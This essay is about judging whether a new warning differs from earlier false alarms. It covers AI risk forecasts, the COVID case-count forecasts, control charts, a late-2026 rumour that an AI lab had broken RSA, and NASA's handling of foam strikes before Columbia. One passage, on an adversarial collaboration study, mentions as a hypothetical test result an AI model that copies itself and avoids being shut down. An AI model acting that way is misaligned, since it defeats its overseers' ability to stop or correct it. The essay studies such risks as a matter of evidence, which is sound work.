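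Sceptics can also defend a more careful version of Guo's argument, that people, including experts, tend to overestimate the harm unfamiliar machines will do. They needn't claim that people feared trains would end the world. Railway madness is a fair example, since the doctors who worried about it were the recognised authorities. On this view, past panics are evidence about the people who sound alarms, so they are a reason to discount how alarmed people are about AI, but not a reason to reject their specific arguments.

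Narrowing the class creates a problem for the other side too. If it includes only warnings of human extinction that many leading experts endorsed, it has almost no members, so it gives little reason for either reassurance or alarm. With no earlier cases, Laplace's rule would give the next such warning a 50% chance of being true, but that figure comes entirely from the rule's starting assumption.

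No record of extinction warnings can include a true alarm about a hazard that then killed everyone, because nobody would be left to compile it. The count of such alarms will therefore be zero whether the danger was small or large. Smaller disasters do leave survivors, so a history of disasters and narrow escapes is more informative than the fact that humanity is still here.

### Warnings about earlier AI models

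Earlier warnings about AI itself are a closer comparison. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist who moderated the discussion with Guo, said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended.

The same forum writer looked for the failed predictions behind this charge. Five published examples of the charge, from a Forbes article to social media posts, cited none. The writer then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved wrong, but no reply gave one. Several people mentioned OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay the release of GPT-2, but that decision concerned misinformation and other misuse.

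This is weak evidence that no such predictions exist. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of the writer's followers were on the writer's side of the debate. The writer acknowledged both points and the difficulty of proving a negative. Still, critics had an incentive to produce any embarrassing example they had, so their failure to do so is some evidence that there are none.

Some replies came close. The campaign group StopAI reportedly claimed that every model trained with more than 10²³ calculations risked causing extinction, and demanded that companies delete such models, but later removed the claim from its website. The writer couldn't confirm this but thought it the clearest case of crying wolf. A 2023 report by The Future Society, a non-profit, classed models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ calculations as able to threaten humanity's existence if their goals were badly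 wrong. It recommended that developers pause or withdraw any that they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released a model above the lower limit, Llama 2-70B, for anyone to download. The writer called the limit a mistake but not a failed prediction, because proposing precautions is not the same as predicting disaster without them.

That distinction is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the sceptics. Like the shepherd's sale of his flock, a call for strict precautions is a clue to how likely its supporters think a disaster is. Demanding a specific prediction also excludes vague warnings, which annoy sceptics most. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction from AI, has repeatedly refused to say when it might happen. The writer admitted that listeners have every right to be suspicious of a disaster that can always be postponed. Forecasters may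 have no failed predictions because they were careful or because they predicted nothing that anyone could check.

Other warnings are still unresolved. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, expected AI to become more intelligent than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast a false alarm before 2043. One writer proposed an earlier test, under which it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared within ten years.

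A false-alarm rate requires a count of all the warnings about AI models, including those about lesser harms that came true, so even a complete list of failed predictions would not be enough. Neither side has made that count, so the record of this class is unknown and a figure such as "0 in 20" would be a guess. The count would also mix warnings about weak models with warnings about much more capable ones, which is a problem if the risk rises with capability, as it did with the drug doses.

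### When no past case seems to fit

If AI has no reference class, as some people conclude, then strictly speaking neither does anything else. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the view that every event is unique in some way and that its uniqueness depends on how one defines the class. Their chapter is about improving forecasts of one-off political events, so they clearly don't regard uniqueness as a reason not to forecast.

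A more modest claim is that the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance, and that a single probability can conceal this. Suppose one side of a die has a star, two sides are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. CSET recommends methods that report both ends of the range, called "belief" and "plausibility". Similarly, the plant's engineers could say that the chance of a leak is between 4.5% and 50%. That may be more honest than 17%, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to evacuate.

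People who call AI unprecedented still reason from precedents. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in 2023 that brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. The worried group were specialists, and nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people who had shown unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Both groups read background material, debated, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. During the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

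Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans reached them. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450.

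Each group therefore had a reference class, and each class has an obvious weakness. Slow change has been normal, but only in a world that has never contained such machines. The extinct mammals did not design humans or choose whether to build them.

The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted. One reader of the study suggested that the group's position required such arguments, because someone who expects a break with the past has to explain why, while someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the past. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when a position requires them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against an argument. The second reader is right that needing a long argument doesn't make it more reliable,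 but the superforecasters earned their records on much shorter-term questions.

The sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of danger, for example if METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The worried group would be less worried if nobody found this by 2030. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of their best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The study had 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so it is better evidence of how the two groups reason than of how common their views are.

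### COVID-19 in early 2020

In a well-documented case from early 2020, good forecasters underestimated a new threat. On 20 February, superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the World Health Organization would report more than 200,000 coronavirus cases a month later. Two weeks later they still saw no reason to change that estimate, according to the Winton Centre's *New blog*. On 13 March, Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) gave their probability as 13%, with 86% on a total between 100,000 and 200,000. Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020) records that the count passed 200,000 on 19 March.

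The 3% was less foolish than it now looks. By 20 February the world had reported about 75,000 cases, nearly all of them in China, where the daily number of new ones was falling. Anyone who took China's epidemic as the model would have expected the total to level off. The relevant comparison turned out to be the countries where an epidemic was just beginning. By mid-March the mistake was harder to excuse. Eurasia Group reported 125,288 cases as of 12 March, about 7,000 more than the day before, and extended that rate in a straight line to reach about 190,000 by 20 March. Steady growth of 6% a day would have given almost 200,000, and the daily increase had itself just risen from 5,000 to 7,000. (Eurasia Group did warn that faster growth could take the total past 200,000.)

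A 3% event should happen about one time in 33, so one miss doesn't prove that the forecasters were careless. Scott Alexander argued in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) that the pandemic was very hard to foresee and that the best institutions missed it, including the stock market, which reached a record high on 12 February. But the result favours anyone who gave a higher figure, because someone who said 30% considered it ten times as probable as someone who said 3% did.

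The episode also shows how generously people can grade a forecast afterwards. Law (2020), in *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, listed this one among the successes because the superforecasters had predicted 100,000 to 200,000 cases and the world reached 200,000 only a day before the deadline. The final count was just above their range, but in early March they had been 96% sure it would fall within it.

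In *Lessons from covid predictions*, a forecaster explains why he wrongly thought in January 2020 that the worry was probably overblown and that the outbreak would level off before it went global. He reasoned that the scares over swine flu, SARS, Ebola and Zika had all fizzled out. By Laplace's rule, four false alarms still leave a 1 in 6 chance that the next is true, which is high enough to worry about. Swine flu did go global in 2009, although it was milder than many people had feared. If it counts as a true alarm about global spread, the estimate doubles to 1 in 3. He was predicting how far the new disease would spread, but he had classified the earlier alarms by how bad they turned out to be.

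Specialists who worked from the details did no better at predicting case numbers. *A quick and crude comparison* describes a March 2020 survey in which 18 experts predicted how many cases the United States would report by a date later that month. Their average estimate was 20,000, but the actual number was 122,653, and only three experts gave an 80% range that included it. Philip Tetlock, co-founder of the superforecasters' company, Good Judgment, told Law that the experts had been very good at warning of the fundamental danger but perhaps less good at adapting as events unfolded. Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022) claims that its forecasters were exceptionally accurate on nine later questions about when travel, sport, entertainment and education would reopen, though this is the company's own assessment.

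### Forecasts of AI and other technology

Forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts on 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which have since been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in 2025. Across that result and three AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%.

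Newer forecasts have had the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecasts were still too low, but the jump was only a few problems.

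Forecasters may be underestimating AI progress again. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April 2026, when the figure was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which measured 3 hours and 6 minutes.

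The 2022 tournament also shows that expecting little change is often right. Across the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about improbable events that did not happen. Forecasters were also too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists.

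Individuals also failed to beat a second simple rule, which assumed that current trends would continue. Both rules rely on the past, but they can give very different forecasts for anything that is growing fast. A sceptic who cites AI's record therefore has to say whether he means that no disaster has happened so far or that the models keep improving at their recent pace.

None of these results shows who is right about extinction. A forecaster can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right that it won't kill everyone. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the participants with the best short-term records tended towards either side on the long-term risks, the correlations were all close to zero.

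## What evidence shows that a signal differs in kind?

Anyone who claims that a new signal differs in kind from earlier false alarms has to point to a feature, or marker, that those alarms lacked. Five markers are commonly offered: a reading outside past variation, a known mechanism, confirmation by a source that fails in different ways, preparations that a bluff would not need, and evidence that the explanation for the earlier alarms does not account for the new signal. A marker is useful only if it occurs more often with real hazards than with false alarms, and all five can mislead.

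### Unusual readings

In 1924 the American physicist Walter Shewhart devised the control chart to help factory inspectors decide when a process had changed. Any process varies a little for many small reasons, which he called chance causes. Occasionally it varies because of what he called an assignable cause, a single reason that somebody can find and fix, such as a worn tool. The inspector plots each measurement on the chart and draws limits three standard deviations above and below the process's normal average. The standard deviation measures how widely the readings usually spread. A point outside the limits is a reason to look for an assignable cause.

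Suppose a gas sensor normally averages 20 parts per million with a standard deviation of 3, and the limits are set three standard deviations from the average, at 11 and 29. If the readings follow the bell curve, about 1 in 370 will fall outside the limits by chance, which is about one false signal a year for an inspector who takes one reading a day. If the readings don't follow the bell curve, the rate could be much higher, up to 1 in 9 by Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for a curve of any shape.

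These limits describe the range of readings on ordinary days, so they can't show whether a new alarm differs from earlier false ones. If the alarm is set to sound at 29, every earlier false alarm also had a reading outside the limits. A reading of 80 is evidence of a difference in kind only if no false alarm has come near 80.

A signal unlike any seen before may still come from a fault in the instrument. NASA engineers call such a reading "out of family", a term that leaves the cause open. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy announced that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The result was six standard deviations from the expected time, which practically ruled out chance, but the main cause turned out to be a loose fibre-optic cable.

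### Known mechanisms

A warning is more credible if someone can explain how the hazard would cause harm, because coincidences seldom come with a good explanation. But people are good at inventing mechanisms, and a real one may be too weak to matter. Edward Teller's fear that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and the fear that embedded chips would fail in the year 2000 both had plausible mechanisms, but calculations ruled out the first and testing ruled out the second. A mechanism should therefore count for much more when it comes with an estimate of how large its effect would be.

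The lack of a known mechanism is only weak evidence that a signal is a false alarm. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer women in his Vienna maternity ward died of childbed fever once doctors washed their hands in chlorinated lime. Nobody yet knew that germs explained this, and many doctors rejected his warning.

### Second sources

In the first worked example, one alarm from a detector with a 5% false-positive rate raised the probability of a hazard from 0.1% to 1.8%. If a second, equally accurate detector also sounds, and the two make errors independently, the likelihood ratios multiply to 18 × 18 = 324 and the probability rises to about 24%.

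Now suppose that steam sets off both detectors on 4% of safe occasions, and their other false alarms are independent. Both will then sound on about 4% of safe occasions, instead of 0.25%. The likelihood ratio of a double alarm is about 20, barely more than the 18 for a single one, and the probability of a hazard is 2%. The second detector adds almost nothing because steam causes most of the false alarms in both. Nuclear early-warning staffs check satellites against radar for this reason.

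In the autumn of 2011, the OPERA physicists repeated their measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos. They again found that the neutrinos arrived early, because the signal still ran through the same faulty cable. ICARUS, a separate detector in the same laboratory, then found that the neutrinos were not early. Before counting a second source as confirmation, it helps to ask what single mistake could have produced both reports. When two newspapers make the same error, for example, they have often relied on the same informant.

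### Costly preparations and old explanations

An army may park tanks at the border either to frighten its neighbour or to attack, but only an army that means to attack needs blood for its wounded, and blood spoils within weeks. If 80% of armies about to attack would stock blood and 10% of bluffing armies would, seeing it has a likelihood ratio of 8. If nearly all armies in both groups would bring tanks, the neighbour learns very little from seeing them. Blood stops being a good marker once the bluffing army knows that its neighbour is looking for it and decides that the bluff justifies stocking it.

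Preparations reveal what people intend or believe, so they are most useful as evidence when the hazard is somebody's decision. When the hazard is a flaw in a machine, they show at most that the people preparing are sincere. Governments and companies spent huge sums on the year-2000 problem, but this didn't make the chips any more likely to fail. Preparations also count as evidence only if the person giving the warning bears their cost, which a consultant who sells repairs does not.

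If toast caused the earlier smoke alarms, the first step is to check the toaster. An empty toaster is stronger evidence of a fire if toast caused most of the false alarms. If it caused nine out of ten, ruling it out gives a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favor of a fire, but if it caused only half, the ratio is about 2. The new alarm may also have a harmless cause that nobody has seen before. The OPERA team spent months eliminating every error they could think of and still missed a loose cable.

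### How much is a marker worth?

Suppose again that a source has issued ten false alarms and no true ones, so by Laplace's rule its next warning has a 1 in 12 chance of being true. The next warning has a marker that none of the ten had. By the same rule, an estimated 1 in 12 false alarms would have this marker. If 80% of real hazards would have it, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ (1/12) = 9.6. Multiplying the original odds of 1:11 by 9.6 gives 9.6:11, which raises the probability from about 8% to about 47%.

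One might expect a longer run of false alarms to make the new warning much less believable, but it hardly does.

| False alarms so far, none with the marker | Chance that the next warning is true, ignoring the marker | Likelihood ratio of the marker | Chance that it is true, given the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 9.6 | 47% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 41.6 | 45% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 161.6 | 45% |

After n false alarms, the starting odds are 1 to n + 1 and the likelihood ratio is 0.8 × (n + 2). Each extra false alarm lowers the starting odds but raises the likelihood ratio, because it makes the marker look rarer among false alarms. These effects nearly cancel, so the signal differs in kind in the numerical sense that the old record barely affects the final odds.

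However, no earlier alarm had the marker, so the 47% is not a measured rate. Laplace's rule gives any warning without a record a 50% chance of being true, and the calculated figure is close to that assumption.

The answer drops sharply under Haldane's version of the rule, which allows for a source that is never right. This version puts the chance that the eleventh warning is true at 1 in 144, and a likelihood ratio of 9.6 raises that to only 6%. But if false alarms might also never show the marker, Haldane's rule puts the marker's rate among them at 1 in 144, and the answer returns to 45%. Someone who readily believes that the source is never right, but not that its false alarms never show the marker, will stay sceptical. We can't tell from the ten false alarms which attitude is correct.

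The 80% chance that a real hazard would show the marker also needs support. If the source has never been right, that support has to come from real hazards elsewhere or from knowledge of how the hazard works. If the chance were 20% instead, the final figure would be 18%. If the 80% is right, a warning *without* the marker should lower the probability of a real hazard from 8% to about 2%. People who would have been just as worried without the marker aren't using it as evidence.

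### Choosing markers afterwards

Every alarm is unusual in some way, so anyone who looks for a distinguishing feature after the alarm has sounded will probably find one. Suppose there are ten candidate features, each present in 1 in 12 false alarms and independent of the others. About 58% of false alarms will have at least one of them, since the chance of having none is (11/12)¹⁰, or about 42%. With twenty such features, about 82% will have at least one.

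The evidence is only that the alarm had at least one of the ten features. Even if every real hazard would show at least one, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.58, or about 1.7, which raises belief in a real hazard from 8% to 14%. Someone who picks out the striking feature and ignores the other nine will claim a ratio of 9.6.

The best protection is to write down the markers before the next alarm, along with how often real hazards should show each one. If the alarm has already occurred, an analyst can review the earlier false alarms and count how many would have seemed unprecedented to someone searching just as hard for differences.

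Finding several markers can mislead in a similar way. Two markers with a likelihood ratio of 9.6 each would together raise belief from 8% to 89%, but only if they are independent among false alarms. At OPERA, a single loose cable produced two markers. It caused an extraordinary reading, and because it was a new kind of fault, none of the explanations the team had used before could account for that reading.

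### The encryption scare of November 2026

Over the last weekend of November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, a form of encryption that helps protect banking, websites and software updates. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number, which means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give it.

The rumours seem to have grown partly out of a real result about something else. On 16 November the AI company Anthropic had privately shared research on lattice cryptography with several cryptographers. Lattice cryptography is a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break RSA. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) traces the spread of the news among researchers to a mid-month workshop at MIT.

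Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on 25 November that he was virtually certain AI companies had results that would break some of the cryptography in use. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), he added that he didn't know what the results were and that the story might have changed in the retelling. Two days later, in *Every call* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he had specific information about a coming theoretical breakthrough, which would not endanger any system in use, but had only heard rumours of more dangerous breaks.

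The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that on 29 November an Anthropic engineer drew attention to the website of a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Hours later, an organiser of the MIT workshop renamed a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". Elon Musk then said he had heard about the RSA break "from a few people", and Germany's cybersecurity agency began to examine the claim.

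The RSA rumour had little support from any of the five markers. There was no unusual reading, although anyone who could break RSA-2048 could easily have supplied one by publishing the factors of a 2,048-bit number, which a laptop can multiply and check in an instant. No company had even claimed a break. In September the same engineer had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help factor an 896-bit challenge number, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. Factoring a 2,048-bit number with the best published method for ordinary computers would take tens of billions of times as much work.

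Nobody had described a mechanism either. Google did publish a new factoring algorithm that week, but Aaronson considered it important in theory and useless for breaking encryption.

The rumour appeared to have many sources, but those sources could easily have been repeating one another. Musk named nobody. The German agency had said only that it was reviewing the claim, but a headline on Tangermann's *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026) turned that into a warning that RSA might have been cracked. Aaronson said in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that he couldn't trace the "chain of custody" of the more alarming rumours.

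The best evidence that the signal differed in kind was the new panel. Its 21 researchers came from institutions such as MIT and Stanford and were unlikely to have joined without good reason. But a theoretical attack on lattices would have given them as much reason to form the panel as a break of RSA, so the panel couldn't show which had happened.

Aaronson still had two reasons to take the rumours seriously. Many earlier rumours about mathematical breakthroughs at these companies had proved correct, and he thought it would be "astonishing" luck if every current system survived AI that was now so good at mathematics. The first reason supports the claim that a result existed, which was true this time, but it is much weaker evidence that people had correctly identified what the result would break. The second is an argument that the base rate has risen, which could be right even if this rumour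 was false.

### Earlier claims to have broken encryption

Similar claims have been made before. In 2021 the German mathematician Claus Schnorr wrote in the abstract of a paper that his factoring method "destroys the RSA cryptosystem", but people who tried the method found that it didn't perform as he had claimed. A Chinese team built on it in 2022 and suggested that a quantum computer with 372 qubits, its basic units, could threaten RSA-2048. They had factored only a 48-bit number, and the doubts about Schnorr's method also applied to theirs.

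Yilei Chen's claim of April 2024 is the closest comparison with Anthropic's. Chen, a cryptographer at Tsinghua University, announced a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems like those behind the new encryption standards. It wouldn't have broken the standards, which use different settings, but experts took it seriously enough to spend days checking it. After eight days, Chen reported that Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found a mistake in the ninth step. He couldn't repair it, so he withdrew the claim.

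Some warnings in this field have been true. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for the new standards, with a program that recovered a key in about an hour on an ordinary processor. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic published two attacks in July 2026, one on HAWK, a candidate digital signature method, and the other on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affected a system in use.

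Critics have dismissed earlier claims either by finding a mistake in the reasoning or by showing that the method fails at the key sizes people use. A new claim has to pass both tests before anyone needs to replace their keys. SIKE's attackers passed both by running the attack.

### What did the lattice papers show?

Anthropic published four papers on the evening of 30 November. The main one describes a quantum attack on structured lattices, whose regular pattern keeps encryption keys short but also gives attackers something to exploit. Two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices. The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which lack this pattern.

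Anthropic also wrote the attack's proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This is a good defence against the sort of mistake that invalidated Chen's attack. But Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, points out that Lean checks only that a proof establishes its formal statement. By Anthropic's account, only AI models had compared those statements with the papers, and human mathematicians had not yet independently checked the proofs. If the AI that found the result misunderstood something, another AI might misunderstand it in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than Lean's check or a cryptographer's reading.

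The second objection holds against the attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that at real key sizes the attack needs vastly more computation than known attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. (NPR gives this figure as a number of qubits, but the group counted operations.) The group used AI models to help with the estimate, but the margin is so wide that even a large error would leave the attack impractical.

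The group said the attack matters asymptotically, meaning that its advantage appears as n, one dimension of the lattice, grows. If the number of components stays fixed, the number of operations grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, which is eventually far slower than exponential growth. Such an attack can be much better in theory but useless in practice. For example, suppose the old attack takes 2 to the power n/2 operations, and the new one takes 2 to the power 20 × (log₂ n)².

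| Size n | Cost of the old attack | Cost of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2³⁹²⁰ |

The new attack needs far less computation than the old one at the largest size but far more at n = 256, the size that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. These schemes reach higher security levels by adding components instead of increasing n. In this example, researchers would have to reduce the 20 to less than 2 before the new attack needed less computation than the old one at 256.

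The review group thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon but doesn't know whether they will make real systems easier to break. Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher quoted by The Block, called the attack impractical but added that "history points to large constants melting". Anthropic called its result "a limited signal" that people might later find weaknesses in structured lattices, and said that its long-term confidence in them had fallen.

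If the proofs hold, the result differs in kind from Chen's as evidence about structured lattices, because his mistake doesn't indicate whether a machine-checked proof is wrong, and because the attack comes with a mechanism. But it gives no more support than his did to the claim that someone can read today's messages. The group advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also advised choosing the highest security level they can and combining methods that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't defeat both.

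### The disclosures of December

Two days later, three US agencies issued another warning. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had told the agencies of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that it was a big deal.

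*ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (The Paypers, 2026) notes that the agencies didn't name the affected systems, so the public can't judge this warning by its mechanism. The agencies also made their assessment with the companies concerned, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

The National Security Agency told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to newer encryption and, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports, to isolate any system they couldn't fix at once. Such demanding steps are some evidence of real concern, but the government had been pressing for the same move since at least June, and it also feared that adversaries were storing encrypted data to read later. Geller's (2026) *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence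 that AI had cracked modern encryption. The warning about unnamed systems is still unresolved, and the lack of checkable evidence for the rumour about RSA is not a reason to count that warning as a false alarm.

### Did silence feed the panic?

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft of Anthropic's results, complained that the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". He asked why "random folks like me" had to reassure people that the result didn't affect cryptocurrencies. According to The Tech Portal, some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms. Aaronson couldn't see why Anthropic hadn't released the paper once the rumours began, since it posed no imminent threat.

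Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, puts more of the blame on the commentators, who she thinks should have waited for the disclosure. There was a case for delay, since outside cryptographers needed time to check what the attack could do and had only two weeks. Reassurance might not have stopped the rumours. Aaronson said publicly on 27 November that the coming result would not endanger systems in use, and the talk about RSA still peaked two or three days later. But he also mentioned the more frightening rumours in that post, and he didn't speak for Anthropic.

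Anthropic's silence was weak evidence that RSA had been broken, though some people took it as a sign. A company would probably say nothing while reviewers checked a harmless result, and it would certainly say nothing while banks replaced their keys. Silence was also not obviously costly to Anthropic, whose share price rose 15% amid the rumours, according to Metz in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. A short statement that the forthcoming papers concerned lattices and not RSA would have been much better evidence, and it would have told an attacker very little. But it would also have set a precedent, because if a company denies every false rumour, people will reasonably treat its next refusal to comment as confirmation.

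## What rules do organisations use to sort new signals from known ones?

The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's attack had to work out for themselves what was new about it. Organisations that receive hundreds of signals a year can't do that each time, so they write rules for telling a new problem from one they already understand. NASA had such rules for the space shuttle, and the European Medicines Agency has them for drugs. NASA still lost the shuttle Columbia and its crew in 2003, partly because managers had come to treat a problem as understood when they had only seen it often.

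### In-family and out-of-family

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) defines an in-family problem as one "that was previously experienced, analyzed, and understood". An out-of-family problem is one "outside the expected performance range for a given parameter" or one that "has not previously been experienced".

Having occurred before was only one of the three conditions a problem had to meet to be called in-family. But the shuttle programme or the design project could approve an exception, which allowed a problem that had occurred before to count as in-family even when the equipment had performed outside its limits. The classification was therefore partly a management decision.

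Two other labels described how dangerous a known problem was. An "accepted risk" was a threat that NASA understood, could not completely remove and thought unlikely to recur. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant the problem posed no threat to the crew or vehicle.

NASA could also declare a problem an In-Flight Anomaly. A named part of the agency then had to fix it, or prove that it did not endanger the shuttle, before the next launch could go ahead.

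### How foam strikes became familiar

At launch the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, rode on a large tank of very cold fuel covered in insulating foam. NASA's design rules required that the tank shed no debris that could endanger the crew. The orbiter's heat shield therefore only had to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a paper clip falling off a table. On Columbia's first flight in 1981, debris damaged the heat shield so much that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have had difficulty clearing the flight if they had known this would happen.

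Foam kept coming off, and the shuttles kept landing safely. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam where struts joined the orbiter to the tank. The Board traced what NASA did after each serious loss of foam, including these:

| Date | What happened | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | A piece of the ramp measuring 19 by 12 inches came off | Repaired the orbiter and closed the anomaly, with no record of correcting the foam |
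| January 1990 | Foam came off the ramp and the area near it | Made vent holes in nearby foam, on an unconfirmed theory of the cause |
| June 1992 | A 26-by-10-inch piece came off, and the orbiter had the largest area of tile damage in shuttle history | One office called it an "accepted flight risk", another "not considered a flight or safety issue" |
| 1993 | Foam came off other parts of the tank on two flights | Called it "in-family" |
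| November 1997 | The orbiter had 308 marks from debris, 109 of them more than an inch across | Called the damage "out-of-family" and tried remedies over nine flights |
| October 2002 | A corner of the ramp measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches hit a booster rocket | Declined to call it an anomaly and asked for a report on the cause |

In 1997 the labels worked as intended. Engineers compared the damage with that from 71 similar flights, saw that it was unusual, and traced the change to a new gas used in making the foam. But managers closed the case once shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", which according to the Board was the level of earlier flights. Comparing a flight with earlier ones can show that something has changed, but not whether the earlier flights were dangerous too.

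On an earlier flight, in December 1988, debris knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis, whose commander said it "looked like it had been blasted by a shotgun". A thick aluminium plate happened to lie beneath the missing tile, and without it hot gas might have burned through the orbiter's skin during re-entry. The debris had probably come from the nose of a booster rocket, so NASA adopted a better coating for the nose and closed the case. The new coating dealt with one source of debris, but the flight had also shown that debris from any source could endanger an orbiter.

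### The case for flying

After a space shuttle's tank lost foam in October 2002, the analysts who studied launch photographs recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly. Managers refused, although NASA had classified every earlier loss of ramp foam it knew about that way. They asked the tank's engineers to find the cause, but the deadline slipped until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's last.

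At the review before the first of those flights, the manager of the tank project argued that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. By Laplace's rule, that record still leaves a chance of 1 in 114, or about 0.9%, of such damage on the next flight, which is a high risk for a crew. Most of the 112 flights were also weak evidence about the damage a large piece could do. NASA knew of only four that had lost foam from the ramp. All four landed safely, for which the same rule gives a risk of 1 in 6. That is probably much too high, because the rule starts by assuming that every possible level of risk is equally likely, but four safe landings were too few to show that the risk was low.

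NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the ramps would not lose foam on the next flight, based on a single loss in 61 flights. The office treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to shed foam, though nobody had ever seen the right one do so. One loss from two ramps over 61 flights is 1 in 122, which presumably produced the 99%. The office started counting just after the previous known loss, so it left out three earlier ones. It also counted flights without usable photographs as flights without foam loss.

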